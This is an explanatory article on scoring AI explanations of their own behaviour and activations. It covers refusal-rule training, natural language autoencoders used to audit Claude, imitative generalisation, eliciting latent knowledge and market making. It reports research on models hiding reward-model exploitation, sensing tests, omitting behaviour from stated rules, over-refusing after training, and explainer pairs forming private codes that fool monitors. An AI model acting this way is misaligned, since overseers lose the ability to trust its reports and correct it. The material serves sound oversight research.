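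Rewarding accuracy can also leave useful detail unrewarded. Suppose the model refuses 85% of these requests when they mention a real person and 55% when they don't, and the two kinds are equally common. A receiver who learns this still guesses "refuse" every time and is right 70% of the time, as before, so the explainer gets no reward. Under the log score, it would get about 0.06 nats per request.

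This matters in practice because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly on the same questions and calculated how well a receiver would do if it always predicted the most likely answer. The highest possible NSG was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B, while the models' own explanations achieved about 35%. NSG would give an explanation no credit for accurately describing the remaining uncertainty.

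### Rules in words

In the second *Self-CTRL* experiment, the explanation is a rule about what the model refuses to do. Pres and colleagues took requests from a dataset that tests whether models keep to their published principles, and sorted them into ten categories, such as privacy and hate speech. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe in two or three sentences what it will and won't write for a category, and under what conditions. Separately, they gave it a request from that category. The model didn't see its rule when it responded, or its response when it wrote the rule.

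Eight copies of the same model then served as jurors, with prompts that gave them conflicting moral outlooks, such as utilitarianism and the rejection of it. Each juror judged whether the response complied with the rule, and the reward was the average probability they gave to "yes". Pres and colleagues hoped that the jurors would agree more when the rule was precise than when it was vague.

Pres and colleagues originally wanted jurors to forecast the response from the rule, as the coin programs do. But the jurors' probabilities varied too little to be useful, and it was hard to stop them from judging whether a response was good rather than whether the rule predicted it. The researchers had jurors judge compliance instead, and they call this switch their biggest limitation.

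Even so, the trained rules helped an outside model predict Llama's behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 400 borderline requests and predicted whether Llama would refuse each one, with and without seeing Llama's rule. The original rules made its predictions slightly worse, with an NSG of −0.09. Training that changed only the explanations raised NSG to 0.81. Gemini's accuracy without the rules was about 73% both times, so the new rules must have raised it to about 95%.

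In another test, Gemini read each rule and wrote requests that Llama should refuse under that rule. Llama refused 36% of such requests before training and 92% afterwards. It also complied with 99% of the requests that the new rules permitted.

This second test has a weakness because the requests Gemini writes depend on the rule. A model can do well with a rule that prohibits only what it reliably refuses. In one example, a user asked Llama to read university applications and flag minority candidates who might struggle with the university's traditional values. Llama agreed, although its rule prohibited promoting discrimination. After training it still agreed, but its rule for hate speech and crime now prohibited instructions for suicide, recipes for illegal explosives and the exact addresses of public figures. No jurors judged that the response complied with the rule before training, but all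 of them did afterwards.

The new rule may be true, but it leaves out that the model will help with discriminatory screening. Judging compliance encourages such omissions, since a rule that forbids very little is hard to break. The jurors were instructed to answer "no" if a rule was irrelevant to the request, but their approval here was still unanimous. The 400 borderline requests are a fairer test because Gemini wrote them without seeing the rules. A narrow rule can still help there if the reader assumes the model will do anything the rule doesn't forbid.

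### Vague rules

In early versions of the experiment, models often gave the same principle for every category, such as "be safe". A model could follow this rule perfectly under its own idea of safety, but a reader couldn't use it to tell which requests the model would refuse. Pres and colleagues reduced the problem by separating the categories more clearly, asking for concrete criteria and using the jury.

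These measures worked less well for another model, Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly all the training requests. Suppose it complies with 100 requests in a row, none of which the jurors consider harmful. The rules "I refuse anything harmful" and "I refuse to explain how to make a bomb" then fit all 100 responses equally well, so the reward doesn't favour the more specific one. Qwen's jurors were almost unanimous from the start, and training made its rules only slightly more useful.

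The log score would have the same problem, because any two rules that lead to the same forecasts on the tested requests earn the same reward, however much they differ elsewhere. Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests close to the boundary, so that the model refuses some and accepts others. The choice of requests therefore determines which parts of its behaviour the model is rewarded for explaining. Pres and colleagues also expect the method to miss rare behaviour, because it rewards a model only for explaining what the model does during training.

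### Changing the behaviour to fit

The ordinary theory of scoring rules assumes that forecasters can't affect the outcomes they predict, but a model in training can learn to change its behaviour as well as its explanations. In the same way, a mechanic who predicts a breakdown could cause it by loosening a bolt. If a model said it would refuse every request and then did so, its explanations would be honest and complete but useless to anyone who wanted help.

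Pres and colleagues used this possibility deliberately. In behaviour training, they rewarded responses for following the model's stated rules and added a second reward that penalised refusals the rules didn't call for. They compared behaviour training with explanation training and with a mixture of the two. Attack success is how often the model complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench collection.

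| Training | NSG | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 15% |
| Explanations only | 0.81 | Somewhat lower |
| Both | 0.66 | 3.5% |
| Behaviour only | −0.29 | 0.5% |

Behaviour training made the model safer, but the model also refused about 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Its explanations became less useful for prediction. The original rules were so vague that following them mostly meant behaving like any cautious model, and Gemini could predict that behaviour without reading the rules. Gemini's accuracy without the rules rose from 73% to 78.5%, so explanations could improve it less.

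The coin reward can give a model a strong incentive to change its behaviour. A model that writes heads 70% of the time and reports this honestly earns −0.61 nats per flip. If it always wrote heads and said so, it would earn zero, the maximum. Pres and colleagues therefore penalised the model for drifting from the flips it had produced before training. Cheah and colleagues' reward has a similar loophole, because a model could earn the maximum by learning to ignore every inserted word and never mention one.

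Subtracting the receiver's starting score, as predictive gain does, would instead favour a model that surprises people and warns them first, until receivers learned to expect this. Suppose a receiver starts out 90% sure that a model will refuse a request. A model that announces a refusal and then refuses gains log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. If it announces that it will comply and then complies, it gains log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. The subtraction was harmless for the mechanic because he couldn't change the buyer's starting score, but a model that controls the outcome can lower the receiver's starting score by doing something unexpected.

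Training only the explanations should avoid both incentives, but the same parameters produce a model's explanations and its actions. Pres and colleagues penalised changes in behaviour in the explanation-only version of *Self-CTRL*, but the model's responses to harmful requests still changed somewhat.

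## Training models to describe their activations in words

Anyone can check a model's account of its behaviour by running the model again, but an account of what happens inside the model as it produces an answer is harder to check. A language model turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer updates every list using the lists for earlier tokens. An activation is the list for one token after one layer. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, each activation contains 3,584 numbers. These numbers hold much of what the model has computed about the text so far, but people can't read them.

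Researchers have trained models to describe activations in words. They don't know in advance what an activation means, so they reward a description by how well another model can predict the activation's numbers from it.

### Scoring descriptions of neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used such a measure to evaluate descriptions of neurons, the small units inside a network that each output one number per token. They gave GPT-4 some text and a neuron's outputs on it, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Another model, the simulator, then used the description to predict the neuron's outputs on a test text (Bau Lab, *Automated Interpretability*). The description's score depended on how well these predictions matched the real outputs.

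OpenAI released descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human-written ones. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on how the neurons responded to them.

An explanation can score well and still be wrong. If a neuron responds to legal language and all the test texts with legal language also have long sentences, "responds to long sentences" will score well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in a larger version of GPT-2. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal influence on how the model handled the concepts described.

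### Into words and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic used the accuracy of such predictions as a training reward. They trained two models together as an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Here the compressed form is English text.

The process starts with an activation h from a middle or late layer of the model under study, scaled to have length 1. The verbalizer is a copy of that model. It receives h in its prompt, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes an explanation z of a few hundred tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's layers up to the one that produced h. It reads only z and outputs its own vector, ĥ(z). The verbalizer then receives the reward

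−‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

which is minus the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in the two vectors. The verbalizer is the explainer and learns by reinforcement learning. The reconstructor is the receiver and learns by ordinary regression to predict h from whatever the verbalizer wrote.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error with explanations) / (average error when always predicting the mean activation).

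This is the predictive gain as a share of the largest possible gain. Unlike the mechanic, the verbalizer receives the exact target. The hard part is conveying thousands of numbers in a few hundred words that the reconstructor can use.

A fresh copy of a language model hasn't been trained on activations in place of words and outputs nonsense when given one, so the researchers began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the summaries. This raised the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

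During reinforcement learning, a penalty based on KL divergence grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from their values after the warm start. This keeps its writing close to ordinary English. The reconstruction reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true.

### What the explanations revealed

Anthropic has used these explanations to test Claude models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the only apparent hint of Russian in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language.

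In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. A separate method that traces which internal features contribute to an output supported this account.

The reconstructor also allows a more direct test. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet about a carrot, the explanation of its activation mentioned "rabbit" as the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

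Other findings are harder to confirm. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, the explanations showed signs that Claude knew it was being tested. They did so 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned this suspicion there, and less than 1% of the time in real conversations. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. When they adjusted the model's internal representation of being tested, signs of suspicion became more or less common, as expected. More realistic prompts also tended to reduce them, although several of those differences could have been due to chance.

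*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that an internal state would pass the same checks even if it only responded to artificial-looking prompts. The checks show that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that this is a belief about being tested.

The researchers tested the explanations in an auditing game where they knew the right answer, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, automated auditors with explanations of the model's activations uncovered this motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so part of the answer may have come from what the verbalizer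 retained of that training. That would still help an auditor, but it would make the explanation a less direct account of the activation.

### False details that earn a reward

The explanations also contain confabulations, which are specific claims that the source text doesn't support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the explanations' claims about the text. Claims about the text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more reliable than claims that didn't.

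They then deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, so they thought further training might reduce confabulation. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a worse trend in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. In September 2026 they repeated the training on three open models and tracked an index that averaged the relative change in the share of unsupported or contradicted assertions and the relative change in the number of writing defects. The index rose with the variance explained during training, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. This doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation, since any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, but it does show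 that the reward failed to prevent confabulation.

Lek and colleagues also checked four verbalizers that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the verbalizers' assertions either had no support in the source text or contradicted it. These figures exclude predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation, which the judge couldn't check.

A language model that read only the same explanations could identify properties of the text such as topic, tense or sentiment, with an average accuracy of 79% to 86% over 12 tasks. It could also pick the real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

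The researchers also measured predictive gain in nats, using questions with two possible answers, such as who lent a book to whom. Without an explanation, the judge was at chance, so a perfect explanation would gain about 0.69 nats. Training on reconstruction raised the average gain from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49.

An explanation can be useful even when it is mostly false, because a false detail can resemble the true one. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give the example of a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The verbalizer's explanation placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. These are the wrong universities, but they still indicate to the reconstructor that the text concerns an American university.

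For two vectors of length 1, the squared error is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the reconstructor turns "a Korean-language event" into a vector whose cosine with the real activation is 0.7. Adding "at Berkeley" raises the cosine to 0.8, and adding "at Cornell" raises it to 0.9.

| Explanation | Squared error | Increase in error if the university is deleted |
|---|---|---|
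| A Korean-language event | 0.6 | – |
| A Korean-language event at Berkeley | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A Korean-language event at Cornell | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true detail harms predictions more than deleting a false one, but an explanation still earns more reward with the false detail than without it. If the verbalizer can't tell from the activation which university the notice mentions, "Berkeley" is a good guess. "At an American university" might convey as much, but the verbalizer would earn no extra reward for being honest.

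Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is less likely to be directly encouraging false claims if their rate stays flat. Lek and colleagues' results partly support this. In their runs, the share of unsupported or contradicted assertions rose by at most 11 percentage points and ended at about 80%, so most assertions must already have been unsupported or contradicted after the warm start. One likely cause is that the warm start used summaries written by a model that had read the text. These summaries included exact names and phrases, so the verbalizer learned to include such details even though the activation may not contain them. The KL penalty then discourages changes to this behavior during reinforcement learning.

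### What squared error leaves out

Lek and colleagues also show that an explanation can give true information without increasing the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and an explanation reveals only that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but right and left average to zero, just as all four directions do. A reconstructor that has to output one direction therefore does no better than it would without the explanation.

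In general, if μ is the average of the activations that fit an explanation, the smallest expected error for a prediction of length 1 is

2 − 2‖μ‖.

Only the average matters. The log score instead depends on the whole distribution, as the table shows for a reader who makes correct forecasts.

| What the explanation reveals | Length of the average, ‖μ‖ | Smallest expected squared error | Gain in log score (nats) |
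|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Horizontal | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Right or up | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1.39 |

The explanations "horizontal" and "right or up" are equally informative, but squared error rewards only the second. Squared error can also penalize false explanations too little. If the activation points up and the reconstructor takes the false explanation "right" literally, the error is 2, the same as with no explanation. Under the log score, a reader who was certain of "right" would receive an unlimited penalty.

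Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, replaces the squared-error reward with an approximation to the log score. Its reconstructor receives the explanation and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and predicts the noise. In their example, the activation points right, but the noisy copy lies almost midway between right and up. Without an explanation, a perfect reader would give "right" a probability of 51% and "up" 44%. The explanation that the activation is horizontal raises the probability of "right" to 96%, so it now earns a reward.

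Flow-NLA repeats this at many levels of noise. If ε is the noise and ε̂ the reconstructor's estimate of it, the verbalizer's reward is

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ,

where E is the average over random noise and λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which runs from −8 to 8. A standard result for models that remove noise gives

log p(h | z) ≥ R − c(h),

where p(h | z) is the probability density that the reconstructor's model gives to the activation after reading the explanation. The term c(h) doesn't depend on the explanation. Raising R therefore raises a lower bound on the log score. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" earns about 0.69 nats more than an uninformative explanation, as it should.

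The table compares the two rewards on the three open models. The last two columns show how well a judge could use the explanation to answer questions about the text, and to predict whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Model and reward | Unsupported or contradicted assertions | Writing defects per explanation | Accuracy on the text | Score for predicting the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
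| Qwen2.5-7B, squared error | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B, squared error | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% | 82.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, squared error | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% | 73.6% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% | 69.6% |

Flow-NLA made fewer false claims with little loss of usefulness, but most of its claims were still unsupported. Its reward increases when an explanation makes the activation easier to predict, and a false detail can do that under a log score too. Lek and colleagues caution that differences in providers and in how the models were run make it hard to credit the improvement to the reward alone.

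A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee success here either. The researchers first tried one called the energy score, which compares the real activation with samples from the reconstructor. As the reconstructor's average predictions improved, its samples became too tightly clustered, and the researchers abandoned this reward.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even an explanation without false details may not describe what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two claims, that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state well enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it. Replacing the second with a false claim about the model's purpose would change the reward only as far as the new wording shifted the reconstructed vector.

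The deletion experiment covered only claims about the text, so it doesn't settle this. Intervening on the model can test a claim about purpose. For example, if a state makes the model soften bad news, suppressing that state should make the model blunter.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested how much the explanations help a reader tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. For each of about 95 chatbot conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts, such as what the user had asked for, and then wrote up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims. A judge read an explanation of one activation from near the end of the conversation and tried to pick the true account.

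The judge ranked the true account above a false one 61.5% of the time when given Qwen's explanations. Part of this success came from clues in the accounts themselves, since the judge still scored 56.3% with an explanation from an unrelated conversation. The right explanation closed (0.615 − 0.563)/(1 − 0.563), or 12%, of the gap between 56.3% and a perfect score. Gemma's explanations closed about 25% of the corresponding gap. Letting the judge read the conversation itself closed nearly the whole gap.

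The judge did much better when the false accounts came from other conversations. With Qwen's explanations, it ranked the true account higher 86% of the time. Denamganaï argues that this is the result to expect from the reward. The reward is higher when an explanation helps to rebuild one activation, and training never requires the explanation to rule out a false account of that activation.

The activation itself may lack some of the missing details, since a simple statistical model that read Qwen's activations directly closed only 17% of the gap. But this doesn't explain the results of another experiment, in which Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. Denamganaï also ran Qwen without the hint to find out whether the hint had changed its answer. A simple statistical model could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned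 the hint, and judges who read them closed at most 8% of the gap.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the explanations for recurring themes, using them to form hypotheses, and checking those hypotheses by other methods. They also argue that an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence that the model took the user for a Russian speaker than a "yes" to a direct question, since the question suggests an answer. Because the reward encourages the verbalizer to encode the whole activation, the verbalizer might report something that the model under study would lie about if asked.

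Šekrst and Geld reply that a complete encoding can identify an activation without correctly describing its role. They add that independent checks are easiest to find for ordinary behaviour, such as a choice of rhyme. For hidden goals or deliberate deception in a real model, there may be no known answer to check against.

### Whether a private code develops

The verbalizer and reconstructor learn together, so they could develop a code like the selectors that revealed a diagnosis through their choice of what to show. Denamganaï proves that a reconstruction score can't detect this. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ any one-to-one rewriting of texts. If the verbalizer applies the rewriting and the reconstructor undoes it, then

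R ∘ σ⁻¹ ∘ σ ∘ V = R ∘ V,

where ∘ means applying one step after another, starting from the right. The reconstructed activations stay exactly the same, however misleading the rewritten text is to everyone else.

This proof covers only the reconstruction score. The warm start and the KL penalty favour ordinary English, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the warm start with keeping the explanations from becoming a code early in training. In some early experiments without it, the explanations became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. They think enough training would probably produce a code, but they haven't seen this happen with a warm start.

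They looked for one by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and the difference didn't grow during training, so the pair wasn't relying much on exact wording. But these changes preserve the claims, so the test would miss a convention in which a particular false claim stands for something else. Reconstruction became much worse when the researchers removed contradictory claims. They expected this, because removing claims removes information, but it suggests the reconstructor had been using some text that a human reader would distrust.

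Denamganaï instead tested the explanations on a reconstructor trained with another verbalizer. If a verbalizer and its own reconstructor share private conventions, that reconstructor should do better with the explanations than the outside one. For Qwen, the outside reconstructor was about as good at separating true accounts from false ones. For Gemma, the pair's own reconstructor had an advantage of 12 percentage points, which disappeared and even reversed when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts. Gemma's pair may therefore have developed some private conventions, but these can't explain why both models' explanations were poor at ruling out false accounts.

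Ordinary-looking text can also carry information without explaining anything. Bazzani and Mossing gave one verbalizer the activations for 12 consecutive tokens. Its longest word-for-word quotations from the source averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the source, with no explanation, accounted for 0.64 of the variance. The verbalizer could therefore have earned most of its reward by copying, although its explanations did about as well as the standard version's on most tests.

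Denamganaï also describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who gave a verbalizer a warm start on implausible explanations. It reached almost the same variance explained as a normally trained one, 0.68 compared with 0.70. But a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normally trained verbalizer.

### When further training stops helping

A verbalizer trained on reconstruction can still express information that the model has but can't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B predict a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, it predicted these more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the text itself.

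Bazzani and Mossing then tracked several such abilities through 500 steps of reinforcement learning. All improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations kept getting better at revealing secret words that researchers had trained models to hide. But they got worse at indicating a book's period and at describing how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction was still improving.

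One possible reason is that explanations have limited space. A sentence about the method used to solve a problem may help an auditor but do little to help rebuild the activation, so the verbalizer replaces it with details that are more useful for rebuilding. The reward depends on how completely the explanation describes the activation's numbers, but an auditor may care about only a small part of what they encode.

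Performance also stopped improving on the question of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. In Denamganaï's experiment, a simple statistical model detected the hint's influence in Qwen2.5's activations, which counts against this as a general explanation. But that experiment used another version of Qwen and read the activation just before the answer, whereas Bazzani and Mossing read it at the hint.

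The researchers also tried rewarding accuracy directly. A language model judge read the source text and several continuations of it, then scored each explanation from 1 to 9 for the accuracy of its claims. When this reward applied throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague, even though the judge's instructions gave almost no credit for vague statements. For example, it described the Cornell notice only as an academic event in a "likely university setting".

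Adding the reward only for a final 50 steps worked better. The explanations' claims about the text became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. The one clear loss was that they less often mentioned concepts the researchers had added to the activations.

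## Proposals to reward AI systems for helping people predict

The verbalizer's reward comes from a reconstructor, so its text can score well without being much use to a person. Several proposals from AI alignment research use a person, or a model that imitates one, as the receiver. They are meant to give people access to what an AI system has learned, including answers that nobody can check.

### Background notes for a forecaster

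A neural network trained on old cases may make mistakes on new cases of a different kind. *Imitative Generalisation* (Barnes, 2021) gives the example of a model that learns dog breeds from photos in which every husky stands on snow. The rule "if the bottom half of the image is mostly white, it's a husky" fits these photos as well as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf". A model that learns the first rule will fail on huskies photographed on grass. People would find that rule absurd even if they had never heard of huskies.

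Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, the proposal that Barnes explains in simplified form, tries to make use of this human sense of what is plausible. Nobody can study billions of training examples, so a computer searches for background notes z that a person can read before making forecasts. The best notes maximise

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

Prior(z) is the probability the person assigns to the notes z being true. P(y | x, z) is the probability they would assign to the known answer y to question x if they assumed the notes were true. The sum covers all the old cases. For the dog photos, the notes would be a guide to identifying breeds.

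The notes are the explanation and the person is the receiver. The first term penalises implausible claims, as Good's measure of strong explanatory power does with γ set to 1. The second term differs from the predictive gain from the notes only by the person's score without them, which the notes can't change.

Barnes describes the training in steps:

1. People judge how plausible various notes are, and how likely various answers would be if the notes were true. They compare pairs, which is easier than naming probabilities. Two models learn to imitate these judgments.
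2. A search uses the two models to find better notes. As the notes change, people judge the new ones and the models learn from those judgments too.
3. People use the best notes to answer a random sample of the new questions. A third model learns to imitate their answers and then handles the rest.

The third model therefore only has to answer the kind of questions it was trained on. Generalizing from old cases to new ones depends on how people understand the notes.

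Christiano stresses in a reply to a comment that the model standing in for the person is trained only to imitate human forecasts, not to get the answers right. This should keep the notes from becoming a private code in which, for example, a patient's height means "pneumonia". But the search could still find notes for which the model's forecasts differ from a real person's, so the model has to keep learning from human judgments of the current notes.

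### Counting the cost in bits

Christiano's formula can also be read as a rule for compressing data. An efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits to transmit something to which the recipient assigns probability p. If we reverse the formula's sign and take logarithms to base 2, it gives the length of a message that first transmits the notes and then uses them to transmit the answers. The best notes make the whole message as short as possible. Statisticians call this principle minimum description length. A detail is worth including only if it saves more bits on the answers than it adds to the notes.

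Suppose a valley has fever records for 1,000 households. Half of them live near a marsh, and 80% of those had the fever, compared with 20% of the others. Mosquitoes that breed in the marsh spread the fever, but many people blame the marsh's smell.

| Notes | Bits for the notes | Bits for the 1,000 answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True: mosquitoes spread the fever | 10 | 800 | 810 |
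| False: bad air from the marsh causes the fever | 20 | 722 | 742 |
| True: mosquitoes spread the fever, and they breed in the marsh | 25 | 722 | 747 |

In this example, readers give the short true note a prior probability of about one in a thousand and the false note one in a million. But someone who blames bad air immediately checks how far each household is from the marsh, and forecasts 0.8 or 0.2. Someone who knows only about the mosquitoes is less sure where to find them, and forecasts 0.65 or 0.35. Compared with the true note, the false note saves 78 bits on the answers and loses only 10 for being less plausible.

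The fuller true note leads to the same forecasts as the false one, but it scores 5 bits lower because readers find its combination of claims less likely. More records of the same kind wouldn't close this gap. They would increase the false note's lead over the short true one, because the prior counts only once, while each new household adds to the score.

The error matters when people use the notes on a new question, such as whether mosquito nets would help. A reader who blames the air will expect nets not to help. If the records included some households near the marsh that had nets, and only 20% of these had the fever, that reader would still forecast 0.8 for them and use an average of 1.92 bits on each, compared with 0.72 for a reader of the fuller true note. Five such households would be enough, on average, to put the true note ahead. The method can reject a false note if the old cases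 include some that the note predicts badly. Otherwise, rejecting it depends on the person's prior.

For an ideal reasoner, the formula gives the right result. By Bayes' rule,

log P(z) + log P(data | z) = log P(z | data) + log P(data),

and the last term is the same for all notes, so the notes with the highest score are the most probable ones given the data. Barnes shows the same correspondence for notes that express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for the number of people each patient infects. In that case, Christiano measures the penalty by the KL divergence between the beliefs in the notes and the person's prior. The readers in the valley depart from this ideal because they don't see what the short true note implies.

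### Notes as large as the model

Christiano had two main worries. The search might be much harder than ordinary training, in which case people would have to choose between a safe method and one that works. And forecasts based on a few pages of notes might be worse than those of someone who had spent years practising on the old cases, let alone those of a large neural network.

To make the search easier, he suggested having people propose notes or edits to them, and training a model to imitate how those people explore. To go beyond human ability, he suggested notes as long as a library. Two AI systems could debate what the library implies about a question and cite short passages, so the person would not have to read most of it. If a library was too small, another model could generate any requested part of the notes without anyone writing them all out.

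In his later replies to comments, he became less optimistic about very long notes. He thought useful notes would be about as large as the neural network they had to compete with, and would have to look quite a lot like its weights. He conceded that finding such notes that people could use seemed really hard, and that it might be "just a reframing of the original problem".

Barnes considered notes that contain a neural network, with labels describing what its parts detect, such as "neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears". These notes would convey knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as how to interpret the shape of a protein. But labelling a snow detector as a husky detector would work equally well on the training photos. Barnes hopes that people would give this label a low prior once they saw that the detector responded without any input from ears, tail or fur. The second term of the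 formula does not reward correcting the label, so the accuracy of the labels depends on how well people can inspect the network.

Even if the notes are good, the model that imitates the people who read them can still be dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, pointed out in a comment that a model trained on N answers and then used for 10N could give a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. It would have about a 90% chance of giving none during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only average quality and that preventing rare failures requires something else.

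### A reporter that is useful to another AI

A different approach is to train a model to answer people's questions using information inside another model. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose footage looks good. But footage also looks good if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast that footage, the predictor must also predict what the thief would do. The aim is to train another part, the reporter, to tell people whether the diamond is still there, based on the predictor's internal state.

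People can mark the reporter's answers only in situations they understand, and in those situations two very different reporters give the same answers. One is a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has worked out. The other is a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that. If a plan is too clever for people to follow and the diamond only looks safe, the simulator will still tell them it is safe. If people make mistakes when they mark the answers, training favours the simulator over the translator, because the simulator copies the mistakes.

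In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, held a contest for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describe the popular idea of rewarding the reporter for answers that help another AI system with some task. In the most common version, the other system had to guess the predictor's activations. Natural language autoencoders use almost the same reward, but their explanations are free text instead of answers to questions.

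In general terms, let h be the predictor's internal state, v the footage that everyone can see and m the reporter's answers. If q is the other system's forecast, the reward is

log q(h | m, v) − log q(h | v).

This seems to rule out the human simulator. Its answers depend only on the footage, so they don't improve the predictions of a capable system that has already seen it. If the diamond is equally likely to be safe or stolen given the footage, an honest answer to that question is worth 0.69 nats.

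The Alignment Research Center objects that the two systems may share a code that people can't read. The reporter could pass on information by varying the wording of its answers or by giving arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Suppose there are 20 such yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is "yes" 90% of the time. Honest answers then carry at most 9.4 bits in total, while answers chosen as a code can carry 20 bits, so lying can earn about twice as much reward.

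Entrants tried to prevent this by removing variations in wording, allowing only a few possible answers, and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The strongest argument for the proposal is that these restrictions make a code harder to use, so an AI system with limited computing power might find plain answers more useful.

But a reporter could still carry the code in its choice among false stories that are each consistent. Many stories fit the footage if people can't tell whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The Alignment Research Center considered it a further pessimistic assumption that such a code would be practical, so it gave prizes to proposals that failed only because of this objection.

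Even without a code, a false answer can help another AI system by resembling the true one. For example, "Berkeley" helped the reconstructor when the right answer was "Cornell".

Researchers are still working on the underlying problem. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues defined it precisely using causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions, information and goals are connected.

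### Paying for changes of mind

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed training one model to predict what a person will finally believe and another to change that prediction. By analogy with a financial market, the first is the market maker and the second is the trader. For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows:

1. The market maker states the probability p₀ that the person will finally answer "yes".
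2. The trader writes an argument intended to change this prediction as much as possible.
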